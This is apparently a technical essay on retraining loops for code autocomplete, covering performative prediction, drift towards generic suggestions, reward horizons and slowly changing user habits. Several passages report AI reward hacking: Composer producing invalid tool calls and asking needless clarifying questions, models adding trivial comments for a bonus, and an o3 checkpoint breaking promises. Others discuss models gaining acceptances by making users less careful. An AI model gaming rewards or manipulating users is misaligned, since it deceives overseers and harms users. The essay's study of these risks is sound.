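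After *t* rounds, the probabilities are proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)*a*(*x*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/*t* would produce the same result. For autocomplete, the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate. Retraining on accepted text therefore optimizes for acceptance even though the operator never defines a reward, and each round has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

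All of this assumes that users' preferences are fixed, unlike in the simulations by Wei and colleagues.

The loop can favour generic completions even if users don't choose them for being generic. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures of ten kinds of object. An image classifier stood in for the users, and the process favoured pictures that the classifier could identify with high confidence, whatever they showed. The classifier's confidence was higher for some kinds of object than others, so the mix became increasingly unequal. Generic completions could spread in the same way if users accept whatever is easiest to check.

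### Generic replies in an early email product

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem in a Google system that suggested three short answers to an email in the Inbox app. The model learned from replies people had sent, not from clicks on suggestions. Its highest-ranked replies still tended to be common and unspecific, although user studies had found specific and varied suggestions the most useful. A model can therefore favour generic completions without being retrained on acceptances. A specific answer can be worded in many ways, which split its probability, while "Yes!" is a single wording that suits many emails.

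Kannan and colleagues penalized replies that suited a broad range of messages. A simple way to do this is to divide a reply's probability after the current message by its probability after messages in general. If "Yes!" has a probability of 5 per cent after the current message and 4 per cent in general, its score is 1.25. If "Sure, I'll be there" has probabilities of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, its score is 20. Kannan and colleagues describe their own correction only as light normalization, but it removed "Yes!" from the top ten replies to a meeting invitation.

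The remaining replies were often variations on "I'll be there", so the engineers grouped replies by intent and allowed only one from each group. The model also strongly favoured positive answers. To counter this, the engineers replaced the third reply with a negative one if the top two included a positive reply and none of the top three was negative. When the team turned these diversity rules off, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5 per cent. The paper gives no separate result for the penalty on generic replies. A later version of the system, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), kept the diversity rules.

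Diversity raised the click-through rate because users had three options. If 70 per cent of recipients want to say yes and 30 per cent want to say no, three versions of yes serve at most 70 per cent of them, while replacing one version with a no can serve everyone. Ghost text usually offers one suggestion, so replacing yes with no would reduce the share it serves from 70 to 30 per cent. A loop that rewards acceptance would therefore discourage any rule that sometimes shows the less common answer.

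### Rewarding more text

An operator can counter the bias towards short suggestions by rewarding the characters that users keep. GitHub compares models by retained characters but doesn't use them as the training reward, so its results don't show what a model optimized for this measure would do. GitHub does report that early versions trained by reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly and added too many comments, so it penalized unnecessary comments.

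JetBrains' main metric in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, the share of code that comes from completions, has the same weakness. If 30 of 100 symbols come from completions and the user then accepts and keeps a needless 20-symbol comment, the share rises from 30 to 42 per cent.

Counting only the characters saved also ignores interruptions. *ChaI-TeA* (2024), a benchmark for autocompleting messages to chatbots, compared suggesting after every character with suggesting only at the ends of words. Suggesting after every character saved about 3 per cent more typing, but waiting for the end of a word raised the acceptance rate by about 130 per cent. A reward for saved typing alone would favour suggesting after every character.

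A size-aware reward can include a cost for rejection. Suppose an operator multiplies both parts of Cursor's simplified reward by the number of lines. In the example where each line is right 80 per cent of the time, the expected reward is

$$n\,(0.8^n-0.25),$$

which is highest at three lines. Without the multiplication, the best choice is one line. Cursor's real reward does account for size, but Jackson and colleagues give no separate result for that part.

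Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a training bonus for responses containing several edits. It compares nine models trained with versions of this bonus to nine trained without it. The median number of edits per response was only slightly higher with the bonus, at 1.41 compared with 1.33, and the median acceptance rate, as estimated by a language model, was lower, at 30.7 per cent compared with 34.4. Some models earned the bonus by adding trivial comments, and the team dropped it.

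The same team later suspected that its completions were too short. It had a language model rewrite 908 short or incomplete examples as longer ones, and a second grader began to reject incomplete code, such as a function signature without the body that the reference answer included. A shorter answer could still pass if it was complete. The average edit grew from 38 to 59 inserted characters, but longer suggestions did not reliably lead to more useful text. For five later candidates, the number of characters users retained after five minutes still fell significantly.

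Some rewards favour completions that are too long. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a completion for its similarity to the real code, and adds a reward for producing exactly one line because extra lines could earn undeserved reward. The added reward suits a task with a one-line answer, but it would prevent an editor's autocomplete model from learning when a programmer wants a whole function.

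*R-U-SURE?* (2023) avoids a fixed preference for any length. It generates several completions, treats each as something the user might want, and cuts the suggestion where its expected value across these possibilities is highest. In tests, this gave a better balance of correct and incorrect characters than other ways of shortening suggestions. But because the possibilities come from the model itself, the method will underestimate how often users want something specific if retraining has already made the model generic.

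### Reference data and users' final text

Reference data can stop the compounding. Suppose that generic completions make up 10 per cent of text written without suggestions, and the operator mixes some of this text into every round. With the acceptance rates of 40 and 30 per cent, the loop settles as follows:

| Share of reference data | Stable share of generic completions |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% |
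| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 14% |

When Ferbach and colleagues used real images for two-thirds of the training data, the mix of objects stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited share of real images failed to protect a generator from users who chose outputs maliciously.

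Training on users' final text also includes what people write after rejecting a suggestion. Suppose that 10 per cent of those who reject write something generic. If the current model suggests generic completions with probability *p*, the generic share of the final text is

$$0.4p+0.1\,(0.7-0.1p)=0.07+0.39p.$$

The first term counts accepted generic suggestions, and the second counts generic text from users who rejected a suggestion. This loop settles at about 11 per cent generic text, close to what people write unaided, whereas training only on accepted text leads to 100 per cent.

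Methods that learn from real code are already common in research. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that rewards for code completion rely mainly on comparison with reference code. *NES* (2025) trains on records of developers' edits, with full reward for an exact match, partial reward for a similar edit and a penalty for anything else. Tencent's Echo also learns from users' final code, but its reported gains don't show whether completions became more specific.

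Even retraining on final text doesn't help if the editor always shows the most likely wording. Suppose the 11 per cent is all one generic phrase, and the other 89 per cent is divided equally among 20 specific phrases. The generic phrase is then the most likely, so everyone sees it. 40 per cent accept it and another 6 per cent type it anyway, which raises its share to 46 per cent. It remains the most likely phrase after every retraining. To prevent this, the operator would also have to change how the editor chooses what to show, for example by sampling from the model's probabilities or penalizing phrases that fit almost anywhere.

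## Can a model gain by making its users more accepting?

Retraining on acceptances favours completions that users already accept easily. It could also favour completions that make users more accepting of later suggestions. Whether it does so depends on how far into the future the reward counts acceptances and how the operator chooses between versions of the model.

### The term that retraining ignores

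Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate the model's two roles in performative risk by writing *L*(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>) for the average loss of model θ<sub>1</sub> on the data that model θ<sub>2</sub> induces. The gradient of performative risk is then a sum:

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\nabla_1 L(\theta,\theta)+\nabla_2 L(\theta,\theta).$$

The first term measures the effect of changing the model on fixed data, and the second measures the effect of a change in the data when the model is held fixed. Ordinary retraining follows only the first term because it treats the logged data as fixed.

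In the earlier coin example, where users' own preference μ and the feedback ε are both 0.2, the two terms are

$$2(1-\varepsilon)\theta-2\mu \quad\text{and}\quad -2\varepsilon\theta.$$

At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the first term is zero, so retraining leaves θ unchanged. The second term is −0.1, so raising θ slightly would still lower the loss by making users more predictable. The terms cancel only at the performative optimum, θ = 0.333.

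Izzo and colleagues estimate the second term from how the data changed over past deployments, which requires at least as many deployments as the model has parameters. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses slightly perturbed versions of the current model instead. Neither method is practical for a large autocomplete model, so an operator is unlikely to follow the second term by accident through either one.

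### How far ahead the reward looks

As *Performative Power* (2022) points out, the distinction between fitting people's behaviour and steering it applies to any objective, including acceptance. A reward for immediate acceptance, such as Cursor's simplified one, credits a suggestion only with the user's response to that suggestion. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is 1 when the user accepts suggestion *t* and 0 otherwise, the suggestion earns *a*<sub>t</sub>. With a reward summed over a session of *T* suggestions, it earns

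$$a_t+a_{t+1}+\dots+a_T,$$

which includes any effect on what the same user accepts later.

Suppose a model can attach a comment such as "handles all edge cases" to its code. The added clutter lowers that suggestion's chance of acceptance from 30 to 25 per cent, but the reassurance raises that of every later suggestion that day by 0.2 percentage points. If the reward counts only the current suggestion, training removes the comment. If the reward is summed over the day, the comment increases it whenever more than 25 suggestions are still to come. On a day with 100 suggestions, the best policy is then to attach the comment to the first 74. The user accepts about 36 suggestions instead of 30, although the code is no better.

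A short horizon isn't always safer, however. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait as an example. Clickbait earns a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Similarly, a user may accept code with a subtle bug today and reject several suggestions next week because of it.

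A longer horizon therefore exposes some drawbacks of influence, but it also gives slower kinds of influence time to increase reward. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which a person's preferences can change once, irreversibly. They prove that a long enough horizon always favours causing the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than any policy could achieve without it. The later rewards are judged by the person's new preferences, so the result holds even if the person would have objected before the change.

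### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

An operator who uses an immediate reward can still favour long-term influence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even when the scoring stays the same.

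They demonstrate this with small "unit tests". In one, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1, much like the reassuring comment. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But the learning algorithm counts only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Defection is the intended behaviour in this test because it shows that the incentive to invest in the future has stayed hidden.

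Ordinary learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. With this loop, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each learner still optimized only its current reward, but those that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them.

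This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same correlation skewed Q-learning, a standard algorithm, toward cooperation even without an outer loop. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, which began from conditions chosen to make this possible.

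Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. When a type of user was shown an article in the top position, their interest in it increased, and users were more likely to return if the top article interested them. The outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. At accuracies above 60 per cent, the selected recommenders had changed users more than unselected ones with the same accuracy. Because the simulation assumes that recommendations change people, it provides evidence about how selection influences those changes but doesn't measure how large they are in real life.

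Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward in one round, the benefit in the next round goes to whichever learner takes its place, so the first learner gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with ten learners and selection after every round. In the recommender simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users. They think it is unsuitable there because the copies become different over time, so the best predictions in one may be wrong in another.

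### Choosing between versions of an autocomplete model

An operator that gives several versions of a model to different users for weeks and ships the one with the most acceptances also runs an outer loop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the general argument that repeated retraining and tuning of recommender systems might favour long-term manipulation, even if each model optimizes only a short-term measure and the operator uses no reinforcement learning.

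Suppose ten candidate versions differ by chance in two independent ways. Differences in suggestion quality change acceptance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and differences in how ready they make users to accept change it with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If both are normally distributed, the version with the highest acceptance rate is on average 1.7 points above the mean, with 1.4 points from quality and 0.3 from readiness. If later candidates inherit that version's habits and the effects add up, ten such releases raise acceptance by more than 3 points through readiness alone.

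Selection can favour a version that makes users readier to accept suggestions, even if that version doesn't represent their readiness or aim to raise it. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. It broke a promise in 87 per cent of trials after training on documents saying that the grader rewarded completing the task, and in 9 per cent after training on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty.

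A shorter comparison does not solve the problem if users have already spent months with their version. Today's suggestions then get credit for how accepting the same version has already made those users, as in the unit test with comparisons after every round. An operator could instead borrow context swapping and reassign users to versions at random every day. Any lasting change in a user would then benefit whichever version that user received next. But this would also hide useful long-term differences, such as users' loss of trust in a version with subtle bugs, and it would not remove effects that appear within a day.

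### When looking ahead helps

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a case in which ignoring influence is the mistake. In the cycle mentioned earlier, the operator keeps retraining a reward model on people's reactions to the latest policy. The policy's full gradient again has two terms. The standard policy gradient treats the reward model as fixed, and a "parameter-steering" term accounts for how the policy's responses will change the reward model at the next retraining. A myopic learner follows only the standard gradient, while a foresighted one follows both.

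The myopic learner seeks out responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining on those responses can reinforce the reward model's errors, a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. In their simplified correction, the foresighted learner replaces a response's score *r* with

$$r-k\,(r-U),$$

where *U* is the response's true value and *k* is larger when training on the response would change its score more. Suppose the reward model gives one completion 0.6 when its true value is 0.4, and correctly gives another 0.5. The myopic learner prefers the first. With *k* at 1, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the foresighted learner prefers the second.

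Operators don't know *U*, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from how scores changed between the last two reward models. They tested both versions on a billion-parameter language model. Another language model compared its answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained in the standard way. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63 per cent of the comparisons and the estimated version won 55 per cent. The theory requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex. In smaller experiments, the collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences.

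In the language-model experiment, a frozen model took the place of people, so the policy could affect which responses the reward model learned from but could not make anyone easier to please. With real users whose readiness to accept suggestions can change, a foresighted learner's objective would also include the gain from increasing that readiness. Foresight can therefore correct a mistaken reward model and still encourage undue influence on people.

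Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender would shift people's preferences and penalizing shifts outside a range considered safe, defined, for example, by how preferences would change without the recommender. In simulations, they could estimate these shifts from past interactions. For autocomplete, the corresponding baseline would be how people's writing habits develop without suggestions.

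### Earned trust

Users may also become more accepting because the suggestions have improved. Someone who has seen a hundred correct completions has good reason to check the next one less carefully. The review *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025) reports that relevant, high-quality suggestions increase developers' trust. It also reports that some developers accept code without checking it enough, while others reject correct code. Higher acceptance could therefore mean that users who trusted the model too little now trust it more appropriately, or that users who already trusted it too much now trust it even more.

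Google's search advertising offers the best evidence from a deployed product that people's readiness responds to quality. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments that typically ran for about three months. Users' willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Taking these long-term effects into account led Google to show about half as many ads on its mobile interface, which benefited both users and the business.

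More acceptance can also come with less checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews in which 400 repeat reviewers assessed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' contributions did not get smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality, so reviewers may have been responding partly to better code. They also reviewed finished contributions, which people usually examine more closely than a line of ghost text.

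### A test with wrong suggestions

The readiness test described earlier gives users of both versions the same suggestions. Hohnhold and colleagues similarly give both groups the same system once the main experiment ends. To track changes in readiness as they happen, they also give the new system to a different random set of users each day and compare those users with people who have had it throughout.

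An autocomplete operator could follow the same design and include a few deliberately wrong suggestions among the test suggestions. Suppose that users of the old version accept 60 per cent of correct test suggestions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If users of the new version accept 70 per cent of correct ones and still accept 10 per cent of wrong ones, they have become more accepting without becoming less careful.

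If they accept 70 and 25 per cent, the verdict depends on how often the new version is right. Suppose that accepting a correct suggestion saves 12 seconds and accepting a wrong one costs 60. If a share *q* of the new version's ordinary suggestions is correct, the change in users' behaviour saves 0.10 × 12*q* seconds per suggestion and costs 0.15 × 60(1 − *q*). Users gain only if

$$1.2\,q>9\,(1-q),$$

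or if *q* is above about 88 per cent. If they also spend one second less checking each suggestion, the limit falls to about 78 per cent. Below the limit, users accept more than the version's accuracy justifies. The operator has to measure *q* independently, for example by having reviewers check a random sample, because acceptances would count the very mistakes that the test is looking for.

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of AI code completion, has already used incorrect suggestions as attention checks. It also measured how long people looked at suggestions and how often they changed or deleted accepted code. Participants accepted 18.4 suggestions on average, with a standard deviation of 30.9, so a few people must have accepted far more than the rest. A comparison between versions would therefore need many users in each group, and all of them would need to consent. The editor should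 remove any wrong code as soon as someone accepts it. Each person should see only a few wrong suggestions, because people who notice them may become more suspicious of everything else.

No one has publicly shown that a deployed autocomplete system gains acceptances by making its users too accepting. Jackson and colleagues report a higher acceptance rate for Cursor Tab, but not whether its users became more willing to accept a given suggestion. For Composer, Cursor's programming agent, they found that an updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Both changes suggest better work, but less careful users would also keep more edits and complain less.

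Cursor also disclosed two ways in which Composer earned reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls (such as malformed requests to read a file or run a command), so the model learned to produce one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it didn't write. The engineers corrected the reward in both cases. These failures are evidence that a model trained on live users can exploit flaws in its reward, but they resulted from how Cursor calculated the reward, not from a change in users' habits.

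## What if users' habits change more slowly than the model?

People who have used an editor for years have habits from models that the operator replaced long ago. But the basic theory of performative prediction assumes that users react to every model as if it were the first, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. If habits matter, the same model can induce different data in its first week and its twentieth, and the early data may mostly reflect its predecessors.

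### A habit that moves 2 per cent a day

Habits add one more number to the two-wordings example. Let *u* be the preference for A that users have picked up from past models, in log-odds. Each day *u* moves a fraction κ of the way towards the deployed model's log-odds *h*, and the next model learns *s* + *bu* instead of *s* + *bh*:

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\kappa\,(h_t-u_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=s+b\,u_{t+1}.$$

When κ is 1, users adapt fully within a day, as in the original example. When κ is 0.02, models from the last 34 days account for only about half of the habit.

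The stable point is still *h*\* = *s*/(1 − *b*), but the loop approaches it at a different speed:

$$u_{t+1}-h^*=\bigl[1-\kappa(1-b)\bigr]\,(u_t-h^*).$$

With *b* at 0.5 and κ at 0.02, the factor is 0.99, so the distance takes about 69 days to halve. If users adapted immediately, a single retraining would halve it.

Retraining more often hardly helps, because users' habits change more slowly than the model does. In the table, each new model learns only from the latest data.

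| Time between retrainings | Days to halve the distance |
|---|---:|
| 2 hours | 68.6 |
| 1 day | 69.0 |
| 1 week | 71 |
| 30 days | 81 |
| 120 days | 137 |

Short tests therefore miss most of the effect. After a week, a loop that retrains daily has made only about 7 per cent of its eventual change. In an A/B test that keeps two versions fixed for a week, habits move 13 per cent of the way towards each version. On the seventh day, the estimate of *b* would be 0.07 instead of 0.5. If *b* were really 0.9, the estimate would be 0.12, and the operator would expect 56 per cent of users to end up writing A when 88 per cent would. Adding more users would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

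A longer test can correct this. Suppose the two groups' log-odds differ by 0.09 after 30 days and by 0.14 after 60. The second month added 0.05, or about 56 per cent as much as the first. If each further month adds 56 per cent as much as the one before, the difference will level off at about 0.20. That ratio implies a κ of about 0.02 a day.

The two-round calculation from Hardt is less useful here. If *s* is 0.2 and users start with no habit, the first two daily updates are 0.002 and 0.00198. Their ratio is 0.99, which gives the right stable point but the wrong *b*. The updates are also so small that a rise of 0.00002 in users' own leaning between the first and the second would bring the ratio to 1.

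### When slow habits steady the loop

The habit loop converges if *b* is below 1 and κ is below 2/(1 − *b*). The second condition matters only if users push back against the model, for example by avoiding phrases they associate with AI.

Suppose *b* is −1.5 and *s* is 0.2. If users respond at once, each retraining overshoots by more than the last, and the model's log-odds go 0.2, −0.1, 0.35, −0.33 and so on. With κ at 0.5, users' habits have shifted only halfway when the next model is trained on their acceptances. The log-odds then go 0.2, 0.05, 0.09, 0.08 and settle at 0.08.

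Waiting too long between retrainings removes this benefit. With κ at 0.5, the loop converges if the operator retrains every one or two days, but not every three, because by then users have moved 88 per cent of the way. With κ at 0.02, the longest safe interval is about 79 days.

A loop with *b* above 1 is still unstable when habits change slowly. With *b* at 1.2 and κ at 0.02, the distance from the fixed point grows by 0.4 per cent a day and takes about 174 days to double. If users responded immediately and the model were retrained daily, the distance would double in about four days. An operator could therefore run an unstable loop for months and see only a slight drift.

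### Memory in the general theory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the convergence theorem to populations with a memory. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution of data from the previous distribution *d* and the deployed model θ:

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

Sensitivity now has to cover both influences. The map is jointly ε-sensitive if

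$$W_1\bigl(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta')\bigr)\le \varepsilon\,W_1(d,d')+\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If ε is below 1 and the operator keeps one model deployed, the data settle on a distribution that depends only on that model. Brown and colleagues therefore look for a stable pair: a distribution that no longer changes under the deployed model, and a model that is the best fit to that distribution. They prove that retraining every round converges to a single stable pair if

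$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1.$$

This is stricter than the original condition, εβ/γ < 1. When β equals γ, the limit on ε falls from 1 to one half. Brown and colleagues use an example to show that the stricter limit is necessary. In their example, the new outcome is 1 + ε*y* + εθ, where *y* is the previous outcome. Under squared error, retraining sets θ equal to *y*, so each round multiplies the change in the model by 2ε. When ε is 0.6, the changes grow by 20 per cent each round.

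The memory in this example accumulates, so if the operator kept one model deployed, its influence would grow until each unit of θ had moved the outcome by ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5 units when ε is 0.6. Something similar could happen in a code repository, where both current suggestions and code accepted in past years influence what programmers write. In the habit example, by contrast, new influence replaces old, so the total stays at *b*.

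The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases because it uses the same ε for both influences. With κ at 0.02, the previous round's data carry over with weight 0.98, so ε must be at least 0.98. Under squared error, the left side of the condition is then 1.96, which is above 1 even though the loop converges. Brown and colleagues describe this kind of habit as geometric decay, in which a fixed share of the data switches to the current model's response each round.

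They also study groups that react with different delays, such as people who use an editor daily and people who open it once a month. If each group responds to the model from a fixed number of rounds ago, the original condition is enough. In their simulation, three groups of 18,357 loan applicants responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that, respectively. The model became accurate long before it stopped changing, except with the strongest responses tested, so high accuracy is weak evidence that habits have settled.

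Memory also loosens the guarantee that a stable model is close to the best one. Brown and colleagues define the best model as the one with the lowest loss once the data have settled under it. Its distance from a stable model is at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where *L* again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The factor 1/(1 − ε) is new, and at an ε of 0.98 it makes the bound 50 times as large.

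### Deploy now or collect more data?

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* distinguishes greedy deployment, which means deploying the model after every small update, from lazy deployment, which means collecting more data first. It also proves that gradient descent can converge whenever εβ/γ is below 1, as full retraining does, which settles a question Perdomo and colleagues had left open.

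Under the paper's guarantees, an operator can make fewer deployments by collecting more data. To bring the average squared distance from the stable model down to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 examples and 10,000 deployments, ignoring constants. Lazy deployment, which collects more data each round in proportion to the square of the round number, needs about 100 deployments but around a million examples. In the experiments, lazy deployment did better when the model had a strong influence. In one loan simulation, where the influence was far beyond the range the theory covers, it needed fewer examples as well as fewer deployments.

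When habits change slowly, waiting between retrainings also gives users time to adapt. Brown and colleagues analyse a method that keeps each model deployed until the data have almost settled. In their simulations, this method sometimes needed fewer retrainings than retraining every round, but it always took more total time to converge.

Waiting for users to settle can also make an efficient algorithm impractical. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen models a year. They prove that no method can use far fewer deployments than theirs in the worst case, but they assume that each deployment reveals the users' full response. With κ at 0.02, habits take 148 days to get within 5 per cent of that response. Waiting that long after each of the roughly 50 deployments needed for a filter with 11 weights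 would take about 20 years.

Users' leanings also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with always deploying the current stable model in a partially performative setting. The extra loss from retraining depends on how far the first deployed model is from the stable one and on how far the stable model moves in total. In their credit-scoring simulation, adding data from people who did not react to the model reduced this loss when those people's behaviour was constant, but increased it when their behaviour varied randomly from round to round.

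Habits make it harder for the model to keep up with such changes. If users' own leaning rises steadily, the model in the habit example stays about 50 days behind the moving stable point, compared with about one day if users adapt at once. Lee and Zrnic's guarantees are also stronger for lazy deployment in a changing environment. Their bound for greedy deployment is useful only if the stable model's movement shrinks quickly towards zero, though they don't know whether a better analysis could remove this restriction.

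### How acceptance changes over months

The value of 0.02 for κ is only an illustration. Google's three-month advertising experiments make it plausible that users' habits change over months. For autocomplete, the evidence comes mainly from acceptance rates, which can change for several reasons at once.

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), a report partly by GitHub, has the largest dataset, covering 934,533 Copilot users. These users accepted about 30 per cent of suggestions in their first three months, and their acceptance rate was still rising after six. Dohmke and colleagues interpret the rise as developers learning to use the tool and trusting it more. But if users had been adapting to a fixed model with κ at 0.02, about 97 per cent of the change would have been over by six months, so either people adapt more slowly than that or Copilot kept improving.

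Their data can't separate these explanations. Acceptances for a given number of suggestions rose even when they compared users only with their own earlier behaviour, so a change in who was using Copilot can't explain the whole increase. But each user gains experience as time passes, so the effect of a better model released in the spring would look like learning. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same day would avoid this problem, but the two groups may differ in other ways that affect acceptance. The least experienced fifth of developers, for instance, accepted 31.9 per cent of suggestions, compared with 26.2 per cent for the most experienced fifth.

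*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) follows 300 engineers at a company that built its own coding assistant. It reports a steeper rise in acceptance, from 4.7 to 38 per cent in six months. Meanwhile, the number of users grew from 10 to 250, and many moved from asking questions in a chat to having the assistant edit files directly. The developers also had to cut the response time from 2–3 seconds to under half a second. Most of the rise could therefore have nothing to do with habits, and the tool is not an autocomplete system.

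Growing reliance is hard to distinguish from growing skill. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) observed people using Amazon's coding assistant on three successive tasks. The share of suggested lines of code kept in their final files rose from 39 per cent in the first task to 58 and then 66 per cent. Participants may have come to depend on the assistant, but they may also have learned how to get code worth keeping, or the later tasks may have suited the assistant better. Three tasks also provide little evidence about months of use. The earlier test with deliberately wrong suggestions would help separate reliance from skill, because skilled users would still reject them.

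Fatigue would lower acceptance. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes a measure that could help detect it. JetBrains counts a suggestion as cancelled if the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, but not if they keep typing, because an explicit cancellation is more likely to mean frustration. If people cancelled more of the same test suggestions after months of use, fatigue would be a better explanation than a decline in quality. However, the most tired users may turn suggestions off, which would remove them from the log.

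Such departures can raise the average acceptance rate even if nobody's habits change. Suppose 500 users accept 20 per cent of suggestions and another 500 accept 40 per cent, so the average is 30 per cent. If 300 of the first group and 100 of the second leave, the average rises to about 33 per cent. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats this as a special case of the stateful theory, in which the mix of user groups changes according to how accurate the model is for each group.

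Past use of a tool doesn't reliably predict who will keep using a new version of it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers who had used Copilot in their editors were more likely than others to try its command-line version. Their odds of trying it were 49 per cent higher if they had 1 to 14 days of earlier use and 83 per cent higher if they had 60 or more. But their odds of continuing to use it were 12 to 15 per cent lower than those of engineers who had never used Copilot in their editors. A log of the new tool's use would therefore include many experienced users at first, but a disproportionate number of them would gradually drop out.

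A comparison group helps filter out changes that affect everyone. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses two years of JetBrains logs to compare month-by-month changes among people who did and didn't adopt AI tools. It measures editing, code reuse and other parts of their work, but not acceptance of suggestions. Because people chose whether to adopt the tools, it doesn't claim that the tools caused the differences.

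An operator could randomly stagger the dates on which people first receive suggestions, much as Google did in its advertising experiments, and use the same frozen model for everyone. Early and late starters would then differ only in their habits. The operator would also have to record what people type after they stop using suggestions, and count them in each group. Otherwise, the early group would contain only those who had chosen to keep using suggestions.

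## Can early suggestions decide which convention wins?

When users' habits change slowly, the retraining loop takes longer to settle, but its stable point stays the same. When suggestions influence users strongly, however, there can be several stable points, and the first model can determine which one the loop reaches.

### A loop with a tipping point

When *b* is above 1, the linear example runs away because nothing limits the influence of suggestions. One way to add a limit is to replace the feedback term *bh* with 2 tanh(*h*):

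$$h_{t+1}=0.2+2\tanh(h_t).$$

The function tanh *h* rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and is close to *h* when *h* is small. A nearly neutral model therefore has a feedback strength of about 2, but no model can move users' log-odds by more than 2 in either direction. Users' own leaning is still 0.2, so 55 per cent would write A without suggestions.

Plotted against the current model's log-odds, the next model's log-odds start almost flat near −1.8, climb steeply around zero and flatten out again near 2.2. The curve crosses the diagonal, where retraining changes nothing, at three points:

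| Model's log-odds | Users who write A | Slope of the curve | Kind of fixed point |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| −1.66 | 16% | 0.27 | Stable |
| −0.21 | 45% | 1.92 | Tipping point |
| 2.15 | 90% | 0.11 | Stable |

Near each fixed point, the slope 2(1 − tanh²*h*) acts like *b* in the linear example, so the point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1. Near the tipping point, each round nearly doubles the model's distance from it.

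With the same users, the loop settles where 90 per cent write A if the first model gives A a probability of 46 per cent, but where only 16 per cent do if that probability is 44 per cent. A model trained on these users' unaided writing would start at 0.2 and move towards A. The loop reaches the lower point only if the first model is trained on other text, such as old public code in which most programmers wrote B.

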